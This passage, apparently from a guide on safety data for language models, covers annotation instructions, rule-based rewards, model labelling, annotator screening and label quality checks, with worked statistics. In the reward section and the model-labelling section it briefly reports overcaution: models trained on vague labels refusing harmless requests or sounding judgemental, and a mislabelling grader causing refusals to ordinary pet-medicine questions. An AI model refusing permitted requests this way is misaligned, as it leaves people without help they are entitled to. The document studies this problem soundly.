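| InstructGPT, training: helpfulness first | First-aid answer | It answers the question directly and respects the wish for privacy |
| Llama 2: deal with immediate danger, then explain risks, then add information if possible | Support-first answer | It follows the prescribed order |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation: harmlessness first in high-stakes domains | Helpline answer | The exception for much more helpful answers doesn't apply to therapy or medical advice |

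The third result also depends on the annotator judging that the first-aid advice carries some risk, perhaps because it makes self-harm seem manageable. Since "harmless first" doesn't specify which harm is greater, another annotator following the same instruction might decide that leaving someone with an infected wound is more dangerous, and choose the support-first answer.

The BeaverTails instructions partly address this. Ji and colleagues told annotators that a flat refusal is safe, but that an answer with more advice, guidance and objective facts is safer. This favours the support-first answer over the helpline answer if the annotator has already judged both safe. That first judgement is difficult because the dataset's definition of self-harm can extend to discussions of suicidal thoughts or plans. An annotator who reads the definition literally could mark a compassionate conversation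 as harmful solely because of its subject.

Meta's safety tests include a harder prompt, from someone who claims to run an emergency room in New York and asks how suicidal people could outsmart the staff. Both a real doctor and a patient planning to do this would have reason to ask. The annotator can't check the claim, so the instructions have to specify whether a model should take such claims at face value, and what it may tell a person whose claim is false. The developer should settle these questions with a clinician's help. Otherwise, each annotator will decide for themselves in the few minutes they spend on each item.

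### Breaking "harmful" into smaller questions

Ji and colleagues first had annotators judge whether a question and its answer were harmful and then rank the answers, all in a single stage. After two weeks, much of the ranking data was unusable. Annotators and researchers disagreed about what a harmless answer to a harmful question looks like, especially about whether a factual error makes an answer harmful and how an assistant should treat subjects like gun control or the legalisation of marijuana. The researchers blamed overly simple criteria.

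BeaverTails replaced the single judgement with two stages. In the first, annotators check each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, including self-harm, privacy violation, animal abuse and financial crime. The pair counts as safe only if it is free of risk in all 14, so a harmful question can be part of a safe pair if the answer removes the risk. In the second stage, annotators see several answers with their safety labels and rank them once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Every safe answer must rank above every unsafe one for harmlessness. Annotators ignore safety when ranking helpfulness, so a more detailed plan for a crime counts as more helpful.

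Agreement between researchers and annotators in quality tests rose by about 15% after the change. It is unclear whether this means 15 percentage points or 15% of the earlier rate. Starting from 65%, agreement would rise to 80% in the first case and about 75% in the second. The increase can't be attributed entirely to the finer categories, because the researchers separated labelling from ranking at the same time and the annotators were gaining experience. Ji and colleagues thought that turning their standards into a series of yes-or-no questions had greatly helped annotators understand what they wanted, which is plausible.

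It did not make the rankings much more reliable. In the larger version of the dataset, annotators agreed on 82% of the safe-or-unsafe labels, but on only 61% of harmlessness preferences and 62% of helpfulness preferences. Guessing would give roughly 50% in each case. The low figure for harmlessness is striking because the instructions already settle any pair with one safe and one unsafe answer. Annotators had looser guidance for choosing between two safe answers or two unsafe ones, such as to prefer the more neutral answer or the one with less legal risk.

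OpenAI had found a related problem early in the InstructGPT project, when annotators judged whether an output was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped this broad question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. A toxic paragraph is harmful coming from a customer-service chatbot but useful to someone training a toxicity filter. They replaced it with narrower questions, including whether the output contains violent or sexual content, denigrates a protected class or gives harmful advice. Annotators can answer most of these from the text alone, though judging whether advice is harmful still requires thinking about consequences. Most of the problems these questions cover were too rare in OpenAI's customer data to show a significant difference between models.

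Narrow questions also make mistakes in the instructions easier to find, though they don't prevent them. OpenAI's published instructions for rating toxicity introduce a scale from 0 to 2 for both toxicity and continuity, meaning how naturally the output carries on from the prompt. They then define continuity on a scale from 1 to 7, but a few lines later describe a plausible continuation as one that scores 2, which is close to the bottom of that scale. Asking annotators whether they understand the instructions doesn't guard against such mistakes, since all 19 who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions had made their task clear. Having five people label the same thirty items separately, then rewriting the instructions wherever their answers differ, works better.

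### Turning the rules into a reward

By 2023 OpenAI was using models to apply written safety rules. Ji and colleagues note that its GPT-4 technical report described rule-based reward models alongside human feedback. OpenAI described the approach more fully in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), which starts from faults in the company's human safety labels.

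Where the instructions had been too vague, annotators fell back on their own preferences, and the resulting models could be overly cautious or judgemental in tone. For self-harm prompts, some annotators favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. Nobody had told them to consider where the user lived. Because this preference affected a large number of labels, correcting it meant relabelling the data or collecting more. Developers face the same work whenever they change their safety policy.

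Mu and colleagues' method keeps the rules separate from the labels. The developer first decides what type of answer each kind of request should get. A harmless request gets a full answer and a request for criminal help gets a short refusal, while a message about self-harm gets a sympathetic reply that declines to give instructions. The developer then breaks each type into statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer is judgemental". A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward during reinforcement learning is

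total reward = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

where r is the score from an ordinary reward model trained for helpfulness, each φ is the grader's probability for one statement, and each w is a weight. The researchers fit the weights on a fairly small set of comparisons in which the better answer is known from the rules.

If "the answer is judgemental" had a weight of −2 and the grader gave it a probability of 0.9, the answer would lose 1.8 points. To deal with the hotline, a developer could add a statement about phone numbers that work in only one country, give it a negative weight and train again, without asking annotators to revisit any pairs.

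OpenAI compared the method with a baseline trained on human safety feedback. It scored both models by F1, the harmonic mean of how often a model avoids unsafe answers and how often it avoids refusing harmless requests, so a near-perfect result on one rate can't make up for a poor result on the other. A model that is safe 99% of the time but refuses 15% of harmless requests would score 91.5. The rule-based model scored 97.1 and the human-feedback baseline 91.7. The baseline was safe enough, but it scored lower mainly because it refused too many harmless requests.

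The comparison somewhat favours the rules, because the test measured how well each model followed the policy that the researchers had used to write the statements. Meta's reward models had a similar advantage on Meta's own tests. The OpenAI experiment also compared detailed rules with human labels that OpenAI considered underspecified. People working from equally detailed instructions might have closed part of the gap, but the experiment can't show how much.

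### When a model does the labelling

A simpler arrangement is to give a model the written rules and have it label preference pairs as an annotator would. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, introduced the best-known version. The model receives two answers and a principle from a short written list, and its choice becomes a label for training a preference model. Anthropic used model labels for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness.

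The most obvious gain is speed. If the example team changed its rule about animals, it could use the model to relabel all 20,000 pairs within hours, while a vendor would need weeks and a second payment. The labels are also more consistent, because fatigue and boredom don't affect the model, and nobody has to read thousands of disturbing messages.

Consistency becomes a drawback when the labelling model makes a mistake. If one annotator in forty thinks that any question about giving medicine to an animal is a request to poison it, the mistake affects only that person's share of the pairs, and colleagues' labels on similar items will reveal it. If the labelling model makes the same mistake, every such pair will be wrong in the same direction. The reward model will learn the error as though it were the policy, and owners asking about their own dog's tablets will get refusals. Running the labelling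 model twice won't reveal the problem, because it will probably give the same labels both times.

Human annotators also fill gaps in instructions, and a developer may not notice this until a model replaces them. OpenAI's annotators could ask the researchers questions, and the researchers amended any instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent. A model given an ambiguous rule will usually pick one reading and return a label. Instructions for a model therefore have to be better than instructions for people, with the exceptions spelled out and examples on both sides of each rule's boundary.

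People still have to decide the policy and carefully label a few hundred difficult items to test the grader on each category. That set needs renewing as users find new ways of asking. People are also the only source of descriptive labels, since a model can only predict whether a joke would offend a particular group.

Recent developer documents describe a similar division of labour. When Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the text to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI applied the idea to content classification in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify content under whatever written policy a developer supplies. OpenAI concedes in its announcement that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better on complex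 risks.

The example team could therefore have people label a first batch of perhaps 1,000 pairs under draft instructions, and revise the instructions until the labellers rarely disagree. A model could then label the clear categories, and the team could check its labels against the human ones. At that stage, people should still label pairs that involve self-harm, medical questions or anything that depends on who the user claims to be, because the instructions for those subjects are the least likely to be finished.

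## Screening annotators before they start

If a model labels the clear cases, people label the hard ones, and the developer has to decide whom to trust with them. OpenAI and Meta published the tests they gave to candidates. Each company had candidates judge answers and write some of their own, and compared the candidates' judgements with those of its staff.

### How OpenAI and Meta chose their annotators

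For InstructGPT, OpenAI took candidates from Upwork and Scale AI and assessed them on four criteria, which Ouyang and colleagues describe:

1. **Flagging sensitive text.** Candidates marked prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings, for instance because they were toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political. OpenAI measured how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels.
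2. **Ranking answers.** Candidates ranked several model answers to a customer's prompt by overall quality, and OpenAI again measured agreement with researchers.
3. **Writing sensitive demonstrations.** Candidates answered a small set of prompts that needed careful handling. Researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the ratings.
4. **Knowledge of groups.** Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

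The cutoffs were 75% agreement on the first two criteria and 6 out of 7 on the third. OpenAI treated them as soft because the fourth criterion has no right answer. The researchers used their judgement to make the final selection from anonymised records.

The fourth criterion is partly a way around a legal limit. OpenAI wanted a team that could recognise offence to many different groups, but Ouyang and colleagues write that "we can't hire contractors based on demographic criteria". OpenAI therefore asked candidates about their knowledge rather than their demographics. This is a weak measure, because people can feel comfortable with a subject without being good at it, and someone who wants the job has a reason to claim wide knowledge. A team could follow up with ten test items about each group a candidate names.

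Meta ran four separate tests for Llama 2, each with its own pass mark. Touvron and colleagues give the details:

| Test | What candidates did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in total | 90% on the first section to continue, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| Sensitive topics | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two answers to write | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80%, and 4 out of 5 for the written answers |
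| Grading | 31 questions that asked them to grade answers or rank several answers to one prompt | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| Writing | Answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts, which they chose themselves | An average above 4 |

Strict pass marks on several tests exclude more candidates together than any one test does alone. A candidate with a 90% chance of passing each of the four tests would pass all four only about 66% of the time, if the results were independent. Meta's language test also excludes people who would judge harm well but write imperfect English. That makes sense for demonstrations, which annotators have to write, but less so for preference pairs, where they only have to choose between two responses.

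Neither company reports whether candidates with higher scores went on to produce better labels. OpenAI's paper does contain one accidental comparison of tested and untested annotators. The company hired a second, untested group from the same vendors to see whether people who had produced no training data would also like the model. These annotators agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the tested group.

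This is weak evidence against screening. The two groups may not have judged the same answers, and people can agree on a wrong label. OpenAI's tests also focused on sensitive text, but annotators tagged only 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive, so even much better judgement on those would hardly change an average over all prompts. Still, a team shouldn't assume that a screening test will raise agreement.

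### How much luck there is in 31 questions

Meta's grading test is simple enough to analyse as a calculation. Suppose a candidate has the same probability p of agreeing with Meta's team on every question, and that the questions are independent. The candidate passes with 27 or more matches, so

P(pass) = the sum, for k from 27 to 31, of C(31, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(31 − k),

where C(31, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions match. For a candidate who truly agrees 80% of the time, the chances of exactly 27, 28, 29, 30 and 31 matches are 12.2%, 7.0%, 2.9%, 0.8% and 0.1%, which add up to about 23%. For a candidate who truly agrees 90% of the time, the total is about 81%.

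So the test turns away nearly one in five of the stronger candidates and lets in nearly one in four of the weaker ones. If the applicants were half of each kind, about 22% of those who passed would be the weaker kind. A longer test with the same pass mark, 87%, leaves less to luck:

| Questions | Matches needed | Passes at 80% true agreement | Passes at 90% true agreement | Weaker candidates among those who pass |
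|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 27 | 23% | 81% | 22% |
| 62 | 54 | 10% | 84% | 11% |
| 124 | 108 | 3% | 89% | 3% |

A longer test helps mostly by keeping weaker candidates out. Quadrupling the test's length cuts their pass rate from 23% to 3%, but raises the stronger candidates' rate by only 8 points. It doesn't help much with people near the pass mark. Someone who truly agrees 87% of the time passes a little more than half the time on any of these tests.

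At two minutes a question, 31 questions take about an hour and 124 take more than four hours. The example team could give everyone the short test, then give the other 93 questions only to people who scored close to the pass mark. If it plans to check annotators' work closely anyway, it could also reasonably accept a few weak candidates and catch them at that stage.

The calculation's least realistic assumption is that the questions are independent. If six of the 31 questions concern self-harm, and a candidate reads the self-harm rule differently from Meta's team, she may miss all six and fail, even if she gets every other question right.

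### Careless candidates and candidates who disagree

Suppose two candidates each match the team on 26 questions and so fail by one. The first skimmed, and his five misses are scattered. In one of them, he preferred an answer that names a poison and a dose. The second missed five questions about self-harm. In each, she preferred an answer with some first-aid advice to one that only gave a helpline number, because she thought a number alone would leave the user without help. The team should want to hire the second candidate, or at least talk to her.

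A test of agreement with the developer's staff screens out careless people, but also some thoughtful people who disagree with the staff. To avoid losing the thoughtful ones, the developer can ask candidates near the pass mark to write a sentence explaining each answer they missed. This takes perhaps ten minutes per candidate. The explanations can also expose faults in the labelling instructions. If several good candidates miss the same question for the same reason, the rule is probably ambiguous.

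The staff's answers are also less reliable than a fixed answer key suggests. Ouyang and colleagues report that in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, slightly below the 75% that OpenAI later asked of candidates. A researcher who matched colleagues at that rate would pass a test like Meta's only about one time in twenty. Touvron and colleagues say that Meta first collected answers from several team members, but they don't say what it did when those answers differed. It presumably kept questions with a clear majority. If so, the test covers the clear cases and is a poor measure of how a candidate would handle difficult ones.

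Developers still have good reason to test candidates for agreement, because developers are responsible for how their models behave and a reward model learns more easily from consistent labels. If labels are meant to follow written rules, an annotator who can't or won't apply them is unsuitable, even if she has good reasons. The test should then give candidates the rules and ask them to apply them, preferably including one that some candidates will dislike. Meta's grading test scored agreement with the team's preferences, which is a looser standard and one that candidates can't learn from a document.

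An agreement test is unsuitable when labels are meant to record opinions, because it screens out candidates whose opinions differ. The team could instead test whether candidates read carefully, for example by asking them what an answer contains.

Agreement screening can also make a developer's instructions seem clearer than they are. If a developer hires only people who agree with its staff, its annotators will agree with each other, and some of that agreement would exist without any instructions.

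### Screening a crowd

On an open platform, the developer usually starts with filters instead of a test. Amazon's Mechanical Turk lets a requester, the person who posts the work, filter workers by location, number of tasks completed, and the share of those tasks that earlier requesters approved. It also offers paid filters, such as income or occupation, and lets requesters assign their own scores to workers.

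Researchers disagree about where to set the approval filter. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) reviews advice that has become stricter over time. A 2014 study recommended an approval rate of 95% and 500 approved tasks, while a 2021 study found lower quality below 99% and about 2,500 tasks. Huang and colleagues recommend 98%, which was also the median figure that workers in their survey considered reasonable.

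In their own survey, they required an approval rate of 97% and at least 100 completed tasks, and still had to discard 59 of 207 responses (more than a quarter) as spam or incomplete. They had set the bar lower than usual to hear from workers whom stricter filters exclude, so a typical project might do better, but a filter that lets through this many bad responses can't replace a test.

A very high approval threshold is also hard on newcomers. At 99%, a worker who has done 100 tasks can have only one rejection, while a worker who has done 10,000 can have a hundred. Rejections aren't always the worker's fault, and workers complained to Huang and colleagues that requesters reject work without explanation. The platform's "Masters" badge, which Anthropic required in 2022, is even harder on newcomers. Workers report that Amazon has not awarded it since 2019, so requiring it excludes everyone who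 joined later, however good they are. More than half of those surveyed considered the requirement unreasonable.

Filters based on what workers say about themselves are less reliable still. In the same survey, 52% of workers said questions about their age would lead them to answer untruthfully, and 41.5% said the same about gender. Developers therefore can't rely on self-reported answers to recruit a balanced group of annotators. Huang and colleagues suggest asking for as little personal information as possible, explaining why it is needed and letting people decline.

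They also recommend a paid trial task before the main work. Recent projects show how widely such trials vary:

- *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark on social norms in physical situations, tested 350 people from Prolific on following instructions, understanding its terms, and choosing and writing justified actions. A third of them passed.
- *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark on the safety of AI tutors, gave 33 Prolific workers ten conversations, each already assigned a risk category, and asked them to confirm or reject the category. With a pass mark of about eight out of ten, 24 passed.
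- *MultiProSE* (2025), an Arabic dataset on propaganda, sentiment and emotion, used 100 texts and required more than 70% accuracy on both sentiment and emotion. One member of the research team had written the answer key.

As with Meta's test, the number of questions matters. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, someone who is right 80% of the time passes only 68% of the time, and someone who is right 60% of the time still passes 17% of the time. With 100 questions on a single task and a required score above 70, the first person would pass 99% of the time and the second under 2%. But the longer test's answer key reflects one person's judgement, so applicants are screened partly on whether they agree with that person's mistakes.

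Anthropic's 2022 project judged workers by their conversations instead of their labels. It selected about 30 workers, roughly half from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk, and regularly gave them the high-priority tasks. A larger, less closely vetted group worked mostly on provocation tasks, on a less regular schedule. This division is odd for a safety project because the harmlessness labels came from the provocation tasks.

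Anthropic later found that its workers agreed with its researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. Someone with that rate of agreement would almost never pass a test like Meta's, yet the labels were good enough to train models that people preferred. Anthropic also found that workers' skill at reviewing other people's conversations was a poor predictor of the quality of their own. So a team that needs both demonstrations and preference pairs should test writing and judging separately.

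### Which platform gives better annotators

The evidence from these projects on how the platforms compare is partial. Anthropic tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workers and found their work considerably worse than that of US workers with the Masters badge, though it relied on spot checks rather than a systematic study. It reported that Upwork and Mechanical Turk workers differed more in volume than in label quality. Its selected group had similar numbers of workers from each platform, but those from Mechanical Turk produced 80–85% of the comparisons in a typical week. A team that recruits from both platforms without limiting how much each person contributes will therefore get a dataset that mostly reflects the platform whose workers produce more.

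Pass rates from different projects don't show which platform is better either. Prolific candidates had pass rates of 33% and 73% in the two trials above, most likely because one test was harder. To compare two platforms, the example team would give the same paid test to candidates from both. It would need roughly 90 candidates from each to reliably distinguish a pass rate of 50% from one of 70%. It should then compare the two groups' accuracy on their first few hundred real items, because the platform with the higher pass rate may not have the better annotators.

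### What vendors do now

A vendor usually screens people before the developer sees them, and the developer can add its own test. *MENLO* (2025), a project on how natural AI answers sound in 47 languages, describes both stages. The vendor prepared a video, clarification documents and practice quizzes, and its annotators had to pass a qualification quiz on the guidelines. They then took the researchers' practice tests, which had predetermined answers and a pass mark of 80%. People who failed got more training instead of being rejected, which is kinder and keeps candidates who had only misread a rule.

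The practice tests used English examples, even though the project was about other languages. They could show that an annotator understood what "tone" or "fluency" meant, but not that she could recognise stilted Thai. A team that buys safety labels in several languages has the same problem, because a slur or veiled threat in one language may have no English equivalent to test with.

Vendors that supply specialists increasingly begin with an interview run by a model. The Turkish news outlet Bianet reported in 2026 that candidates for companies such as Mercor and micro1 face a video interview with an AI avatar, which assesses the technical depth of their answers and also their speech, including filler words, pace and enunciation. Candidates with doctorates complained online that they could see no pattern in who got work. Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants, but an acceptance rate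 depends mostly on how many people apply, and random selection could produce the same figure.

If fluent speech affects the score, it is a questionable criterion, because annotators' work is reading and writing. It could lower the scores of non-native speakers and people who stammer, some of whom may be the only candidates who know a particular community well.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on AI interviews. It reports two field experiments on the platform of micro1, where two of the researchers work. In the first, 1,108 candidates for technical jobs completed a 30–40 minute AI interview. Some recruiters then saw the interview report, while others saw only the CV and an automatic score for it. A hiring manager interviewed the finalists without knowing which recruiter had picked them. Of the finalists chosen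 with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others.

The second experiment used the interview in a live hiring process with 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job, and the finalists' pass rate was 20 percentage points higher. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 8.5 points for the first and 11.8 for the second, so the second result could fairly easily be chance. One plausible reason for a real effect is that about 21% of those who completed the second experiment's interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. A human expert who reviewed 60 recorded interviews agreed with the AI on 96% of such ratings.

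Aka and colleagues also used older records to test how well the AI interview predicted the hiring manager's decision. Given one junior candidate who passed and one who failed, predictions from ordinary application data ranked the one who passed higher 62% of the time. Adding the AI interview raised this to 79%. For more senior roles, the increase was smaller, from 78% to 86%.

The interview also drives people away, since about 75% of those invited never completed it. Aka and colleagues found that CV quality, education, experience and gender together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out, and they think motivation matters more. They also cite an experiment with about 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs, in which an AI-scored interview put off the most qualified candidates and women in particular. A vendor might therefore lose some of its best potential annotators before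 assessing them.

The two experiments don't show that AI interviews find good annotators. Success in both meant passing another interview for a technical job, and Aka and colleagues had no data on how people performed afterwards. A programmer who can explain React, a tool for building web pages, may still label a veiled threat as harmless. A developer could ask the vendor for candidates' interview scores and compare them with accuracy on the first 200 labelled items. If the scores don't predict accuracy, the interview is reducing the number of candidates without selecting the more accurate ones.

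The evidence for ordinary written tests isn't much stronger. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) ran two pilots to test whether its pretest improved annotation. In the first, 40% of candidates passed, and the results suggested that the test was not picking out reliable annotators. The second pilot added three harder questions that asked candidates to compare two recordings. The pass rate fell to 23.5% but quality improved only marginally, so the new questions were dropped. Recognising emotion in a voice is a different skill from applying a safety rule, but safety teams probably can't assume that a stricter test is better either, and a pilot is the way to find out.

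### Screening people who have already finished

A team that reuses public data can't test the annotators itself. It can look up how the original project chose them, but the documentation is often incomplete. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 research papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers often stated how the project had recruited its annotators and what expertise they had, but often left out whether they had any training, how well they knew the language, and how closely they agreed with each other.

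If the dataset identifies which annotator produced each label, even by a code, the team can still screen annotators after the fact. *Auto-Features* (2026), which describes a collection of car advertisements, used a language model to relabel all 5,440 records. The researchers then compared the labels from each of 44 annotator accounts with the model's and, where possible, with other annotators' labels. They had decided in advance to flag only accounts that did badly on both comparisons, and they flagged none because too few records had a second human label.

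The researchers then removed two accounts that had done badly against the model alone. Their chance-corrected agreement with it was 0.03 and 0.23, compared with 0.64 between human annotators. The first figure came from six records, too small a sample to rely on by itself, but the researchers read every affected record and confirmed that both annotators had misunderstood the task. Replacing their 30 labels with the model's raised overall agreement between people and the model only from 0.687 to 0.693.

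On safety data, this method carries the same risk as Meta's test, except that a model replaces the staff. An annotator who often disagrees with the model may be careless, or may understand a slur or a threat that the model mislabels. The team should read a sample of the disputed items before dropping anyone, and should be more reluctant to drop an annotator whose colleagues agree with her.

Many datasets lack annotator codes because they could compromise workers' privacy. Huang and colleagues advise researchers to delete Mechanical Turk worker IDs, because an online search can connect an ID to a person's name, photographs and product reviews. A project that plans to publish its data can replace each ID with a random code, which hides the person's account but still lets later users find all the labels by the same person.

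## Checking the work as it arrives

Annotators who pass a screening test can still do poor work afterwards. Peking University bought its labels for BeaverTails from the vendor AIJet Data, which picked 70 annotators from a pool of about 200. All 70 had matched the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. Ji and colleagues report that on the real work, agreement with the researchers started at only 60–70%. The test may have contained clearer cases, or people may have read more carefully during it than in an eight-hour working day. The researchers found the problem because they kept checking labels after the test.

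Developers have four main checks, and most projects combine several because each one misses something.

| Check | How it works | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | Annotators unknowingly label test items whose answers the developer already has | Careless or confused individuals | Trouble with hard cases; errors in the answer key |
| Repeated labelling | Several people label the same item separately | Random slips and unclear rules | Mistakes that everyone makes |
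| Expert review | A trained reviewer reads the work, then corrects or rejects it | Subtle faults, especially in written answers | The reviewer's own blind spots |
| Batch acceptance | The developer checks a sample of each delivery and rejects the delivery if too many labels are wrong | Deliveries that are poor overall | Mistakes confined to one subject |

### Gold items

Somebody has to decide the right answers to gold items. For a 2019 OpenAI project on fine-tuning language models, Scale AI taught the task to a few trusted annotators, who then labeled a large number of items. The items that several of them agreed on became gold items, which Scale mixed into its freelancers' work.

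This method is cheap, but it favours clear cases, as screening tests tend to. Gold items can also become easier to recognise over time. OpenAI's came from the original model, and as training changed the model's writing, they began to look different from the newer items. Annotators who recognise the test items can be careful with those alone.

Google took more care over its 100 reference conversations for LaMDA. According to Thoppilan and colleagues, four specialists in fairness, user experience and machine learning judged the conversations and also named the safety rule behind each judgement. A reviewer can therefore tell an annotator which rule she missed, as well as that she was wrong. Google had also tested several versions of the task on ten people, who labelled 25 conversations each, and changed the design in response to their feedback.

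The mix of safe and unsafe gold items matters too. Of the 48,348 LaMDA replies in Google's safety data, 86% were safe. Someone who clicked "safe" every time without reading would score 86% on gold items with the same mix. If half the items were unsafe, that score would drop to 50%, and the team would notice within a day.

If gold items make up 5% of the work, an annotator who labels 1,000 of the example team's pairs sees 50 gold items. That is a small test, and someone who is right 90% of the time could easily score anywhere from 82% to 98% on it. A low score therefore justifies reading more of a person's work, but not dismissing them.

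### When 86% agreement means very little

A developer can measure agreement without an answer key by having more than one annotator label the same items. The simplest measure is the percentage of items that two annotators label the same way, but this can look high when nearly all the items have the same answer.

Suppose that two annotators each label 90% of a set of replies safe, and that they agree on 86%. If each had handed out labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would have agreed on 82% by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

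κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Out of 100 replies, the two annotators agree that 83 are safe and 3 are unsafe, and they disagree on the other 14. Each flags 10 replies as unsafe, but only 3 of those are the same. Although the annotators agree 86% of the time, a team that wants a model to recognise unsafe replies learns very little from their labels about which replies are unsafe.

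BeaverTails annotators agreed on 82% of safe-or-unsafe labels, which is lower than 86%, but only about 45% of the items were safe. If every annotator used the two labels in roughly those proportions, chance would produce 51% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.63. Kappa is much lower for the preference labels. Annotators agreed on 61% of harmlessness preferences and 62% of helpfulness preferences, against 50% by chance, which gives kappas of 0.22 and 0.25.

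Kappa also depends on the mix of items. Suppose two annotators each catch 80% of unsafe replies, wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, and make unrelated mistakes. Their kappa is 0.58 if half the replies are unsafe but 0.33 if only 5% are, although neither annotator has become worse at the job. So a team shouldn't compare kappas from datasets with very different mixes, or set a single minimum kappa for every category of harm. It is better to report raw agreement and kappa along with the number of unsafe items both annotators caught, which is the easiest of the three to explain to someone who has never heard of kappa.

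### What more votes can and can't fix

When several people label the same item, teams usually choose the final label by majority vote. If three annotators are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three are right on 42% of items and exactly two are right on another 42%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. With five annotators, it is right 90% of the time. For its 20,000 pairs, the example team would pay for 60,000 judgements to gain 9 percentage points of accuracy over a single annotator, or 100,000 to gain 15.

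The calculation depends heavily on the mistakes being unrelated. Suppose instead that everyone misreads the rule that applies to 15% of the items, and that the remaining mistakes are random slips. Each person is still right 75% of the time, but three votes raise accuracy to just 82% and five to 84%, and more voters can't raise it above 85%. If all the mistakes come from a shared misunderstanding, voting doesn't improve accuracy.

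For LaMDA, Google had five people judge whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting, and three judge whether it was safe. A reply counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of the three answered "no" when asked whether it broke that rule, so a "maybe" counted against the reply. Because votes were counted separately for each rule, a reply that all three annotators considered unsafe could still count as safe. If one thought it harmful, another thought it biased and the third thought it misinformation, each rule would still have two "no" votes.

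A majority vote is a questionable way to label subtle harm. If each annotator has a 40% chance of noticing a veiled threat, at least two out of three will notice it only 35% of the time, which is worse than using one annotator. At least one of the three will notice it 78% of the time. But accepting any single flag would produce more false positives. If each annotator wrongly flags 5% of safe replies, about 14% of safe replies will be flagged by at least one of the three, and under 1% by a majority.

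One compromise is to send an item to an expert when one of three annotators objects, instead of going with the majority. The expert may find a careless mistake, a threat that the other two missed, or a disagreement about values that more checking won't settle.

Asking annotators a different question can also help. In 2019, OpenAI researchers found that both they and their annotators struggled to be consistent when picking the best of four summaries that each had some fault. They suggested asking annotators to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. Two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real.

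### Accepting or rejecting a batch

BeaverTails had two layers of review. AIJet's quality team checked every pair in a finished batch, then passed the batch to Ji and colleagues, who checked a sample of at least 10%. They accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. At least two researchers had to inspect a batch before they could reject it. The researchers did not require 100% agreement because they thought it was unachievable, commercially unviable for the vendor, and likely to add more of their own biases.

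The researchers rejected every batch in the first two weeks. AIJet urgently asked for face-to-face meetings, and during April and May the two sides discussed annotators' questions almost every day. Over two months, agreement rose to between 88% and 92%. The researchers attribute much of the improvement to their revised criteria, but the rejections prompted AIJet to ask for the meetings.

AIJet's quality team had already reviewed all the rejected batches. Reviewers who share the annotators' misunderstanding will approve the same wrong labels, so the developer still needs to check a sample itself, even if the vendor promises to review all of the work.

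The larger the sample, the more a developer can trust it. Suppose the developer checks 100 labels from each batch and accepts the batch if at least 90 are right. A bad batch, with 85% of its labels correct, will pass by chance about one time in ten, and a good batch, with 92% correct, will fail about one time in six.

| Labels checked | Batch 85% correct: chance of passing | Batch 92% correct: chance of failing |
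|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 18% |
| 400 | 0.2% | 6% |

A rule that sets the sample as a percentage is therefore risky for small batches. Ten per cent of a batch of 200 is 20 labels, and if the batch is 85% correct, there is a 40% chance that at least 18 of those will be right. A vendor that delivers in small batches will get more bad work through, whether it means to or not. The example team would do better to check a fixed number of labels, at least 100, whatever the size of the delivery. It should also ask what changed in any batch that the vendor sends back, because submitting the 85% batch a second time, with a fresh sample, raises its chance of getting through from 10% to 19%.

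BeaverTails batches with 88–92% agreement were close enough to the threshold that chance decided whether many of them passed. If 100 labels were checked, a batch at 88% would pass about a third of the time, and a batch at 92% would pass a little over 80% of the time. A batch at 65% would almost never pass, so chance does not explain the early rejections.

The 90% threshold is also consistent with the 82% agreement between annotators. If two people are each right 90% of the time about a yes-or-no label and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they will agree 82% of the time. The safety labels in BeaverTails look very much like the work of annotators who were about 90% accurate by the researchers' standard. The same calculation for the harmlessness rankings, where agreement was 61%, gives an accuracy of only about 73%, though the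 idea of a correct ranking is shaky when two answers are nearly equal. A team that buys both kinds of label should set a separate threshold for each, because good safety labels could make up for poor rankings under a combined threshold.

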